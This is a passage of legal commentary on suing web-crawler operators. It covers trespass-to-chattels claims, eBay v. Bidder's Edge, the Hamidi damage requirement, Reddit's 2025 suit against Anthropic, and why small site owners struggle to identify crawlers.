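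Site owners can still sue for trespass to chattels, as eBay did against Bidder's Edge. Reddit included this claim when it sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic's bots had visited its site more than 100,000 times after the company said they had stopped. Since the Hamidi decision, California law has required proof that such visits impaired the owner's servers. Reddit would have trouble proving this on these numbers, because Bidder's Edge made that many requests to eBay in a single day. Reddit's main grievance was that Anthropic had used its members' posts commercially without a licence.

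The owner of a small site that crashes has a much better claim of damage, but usually can't identify whom to sue. Signatures and receipts would identify the crawler operators who use them. To identify the others, the owner would need records from proxy companies, and few volunteers could afford the lawsuit to get them.
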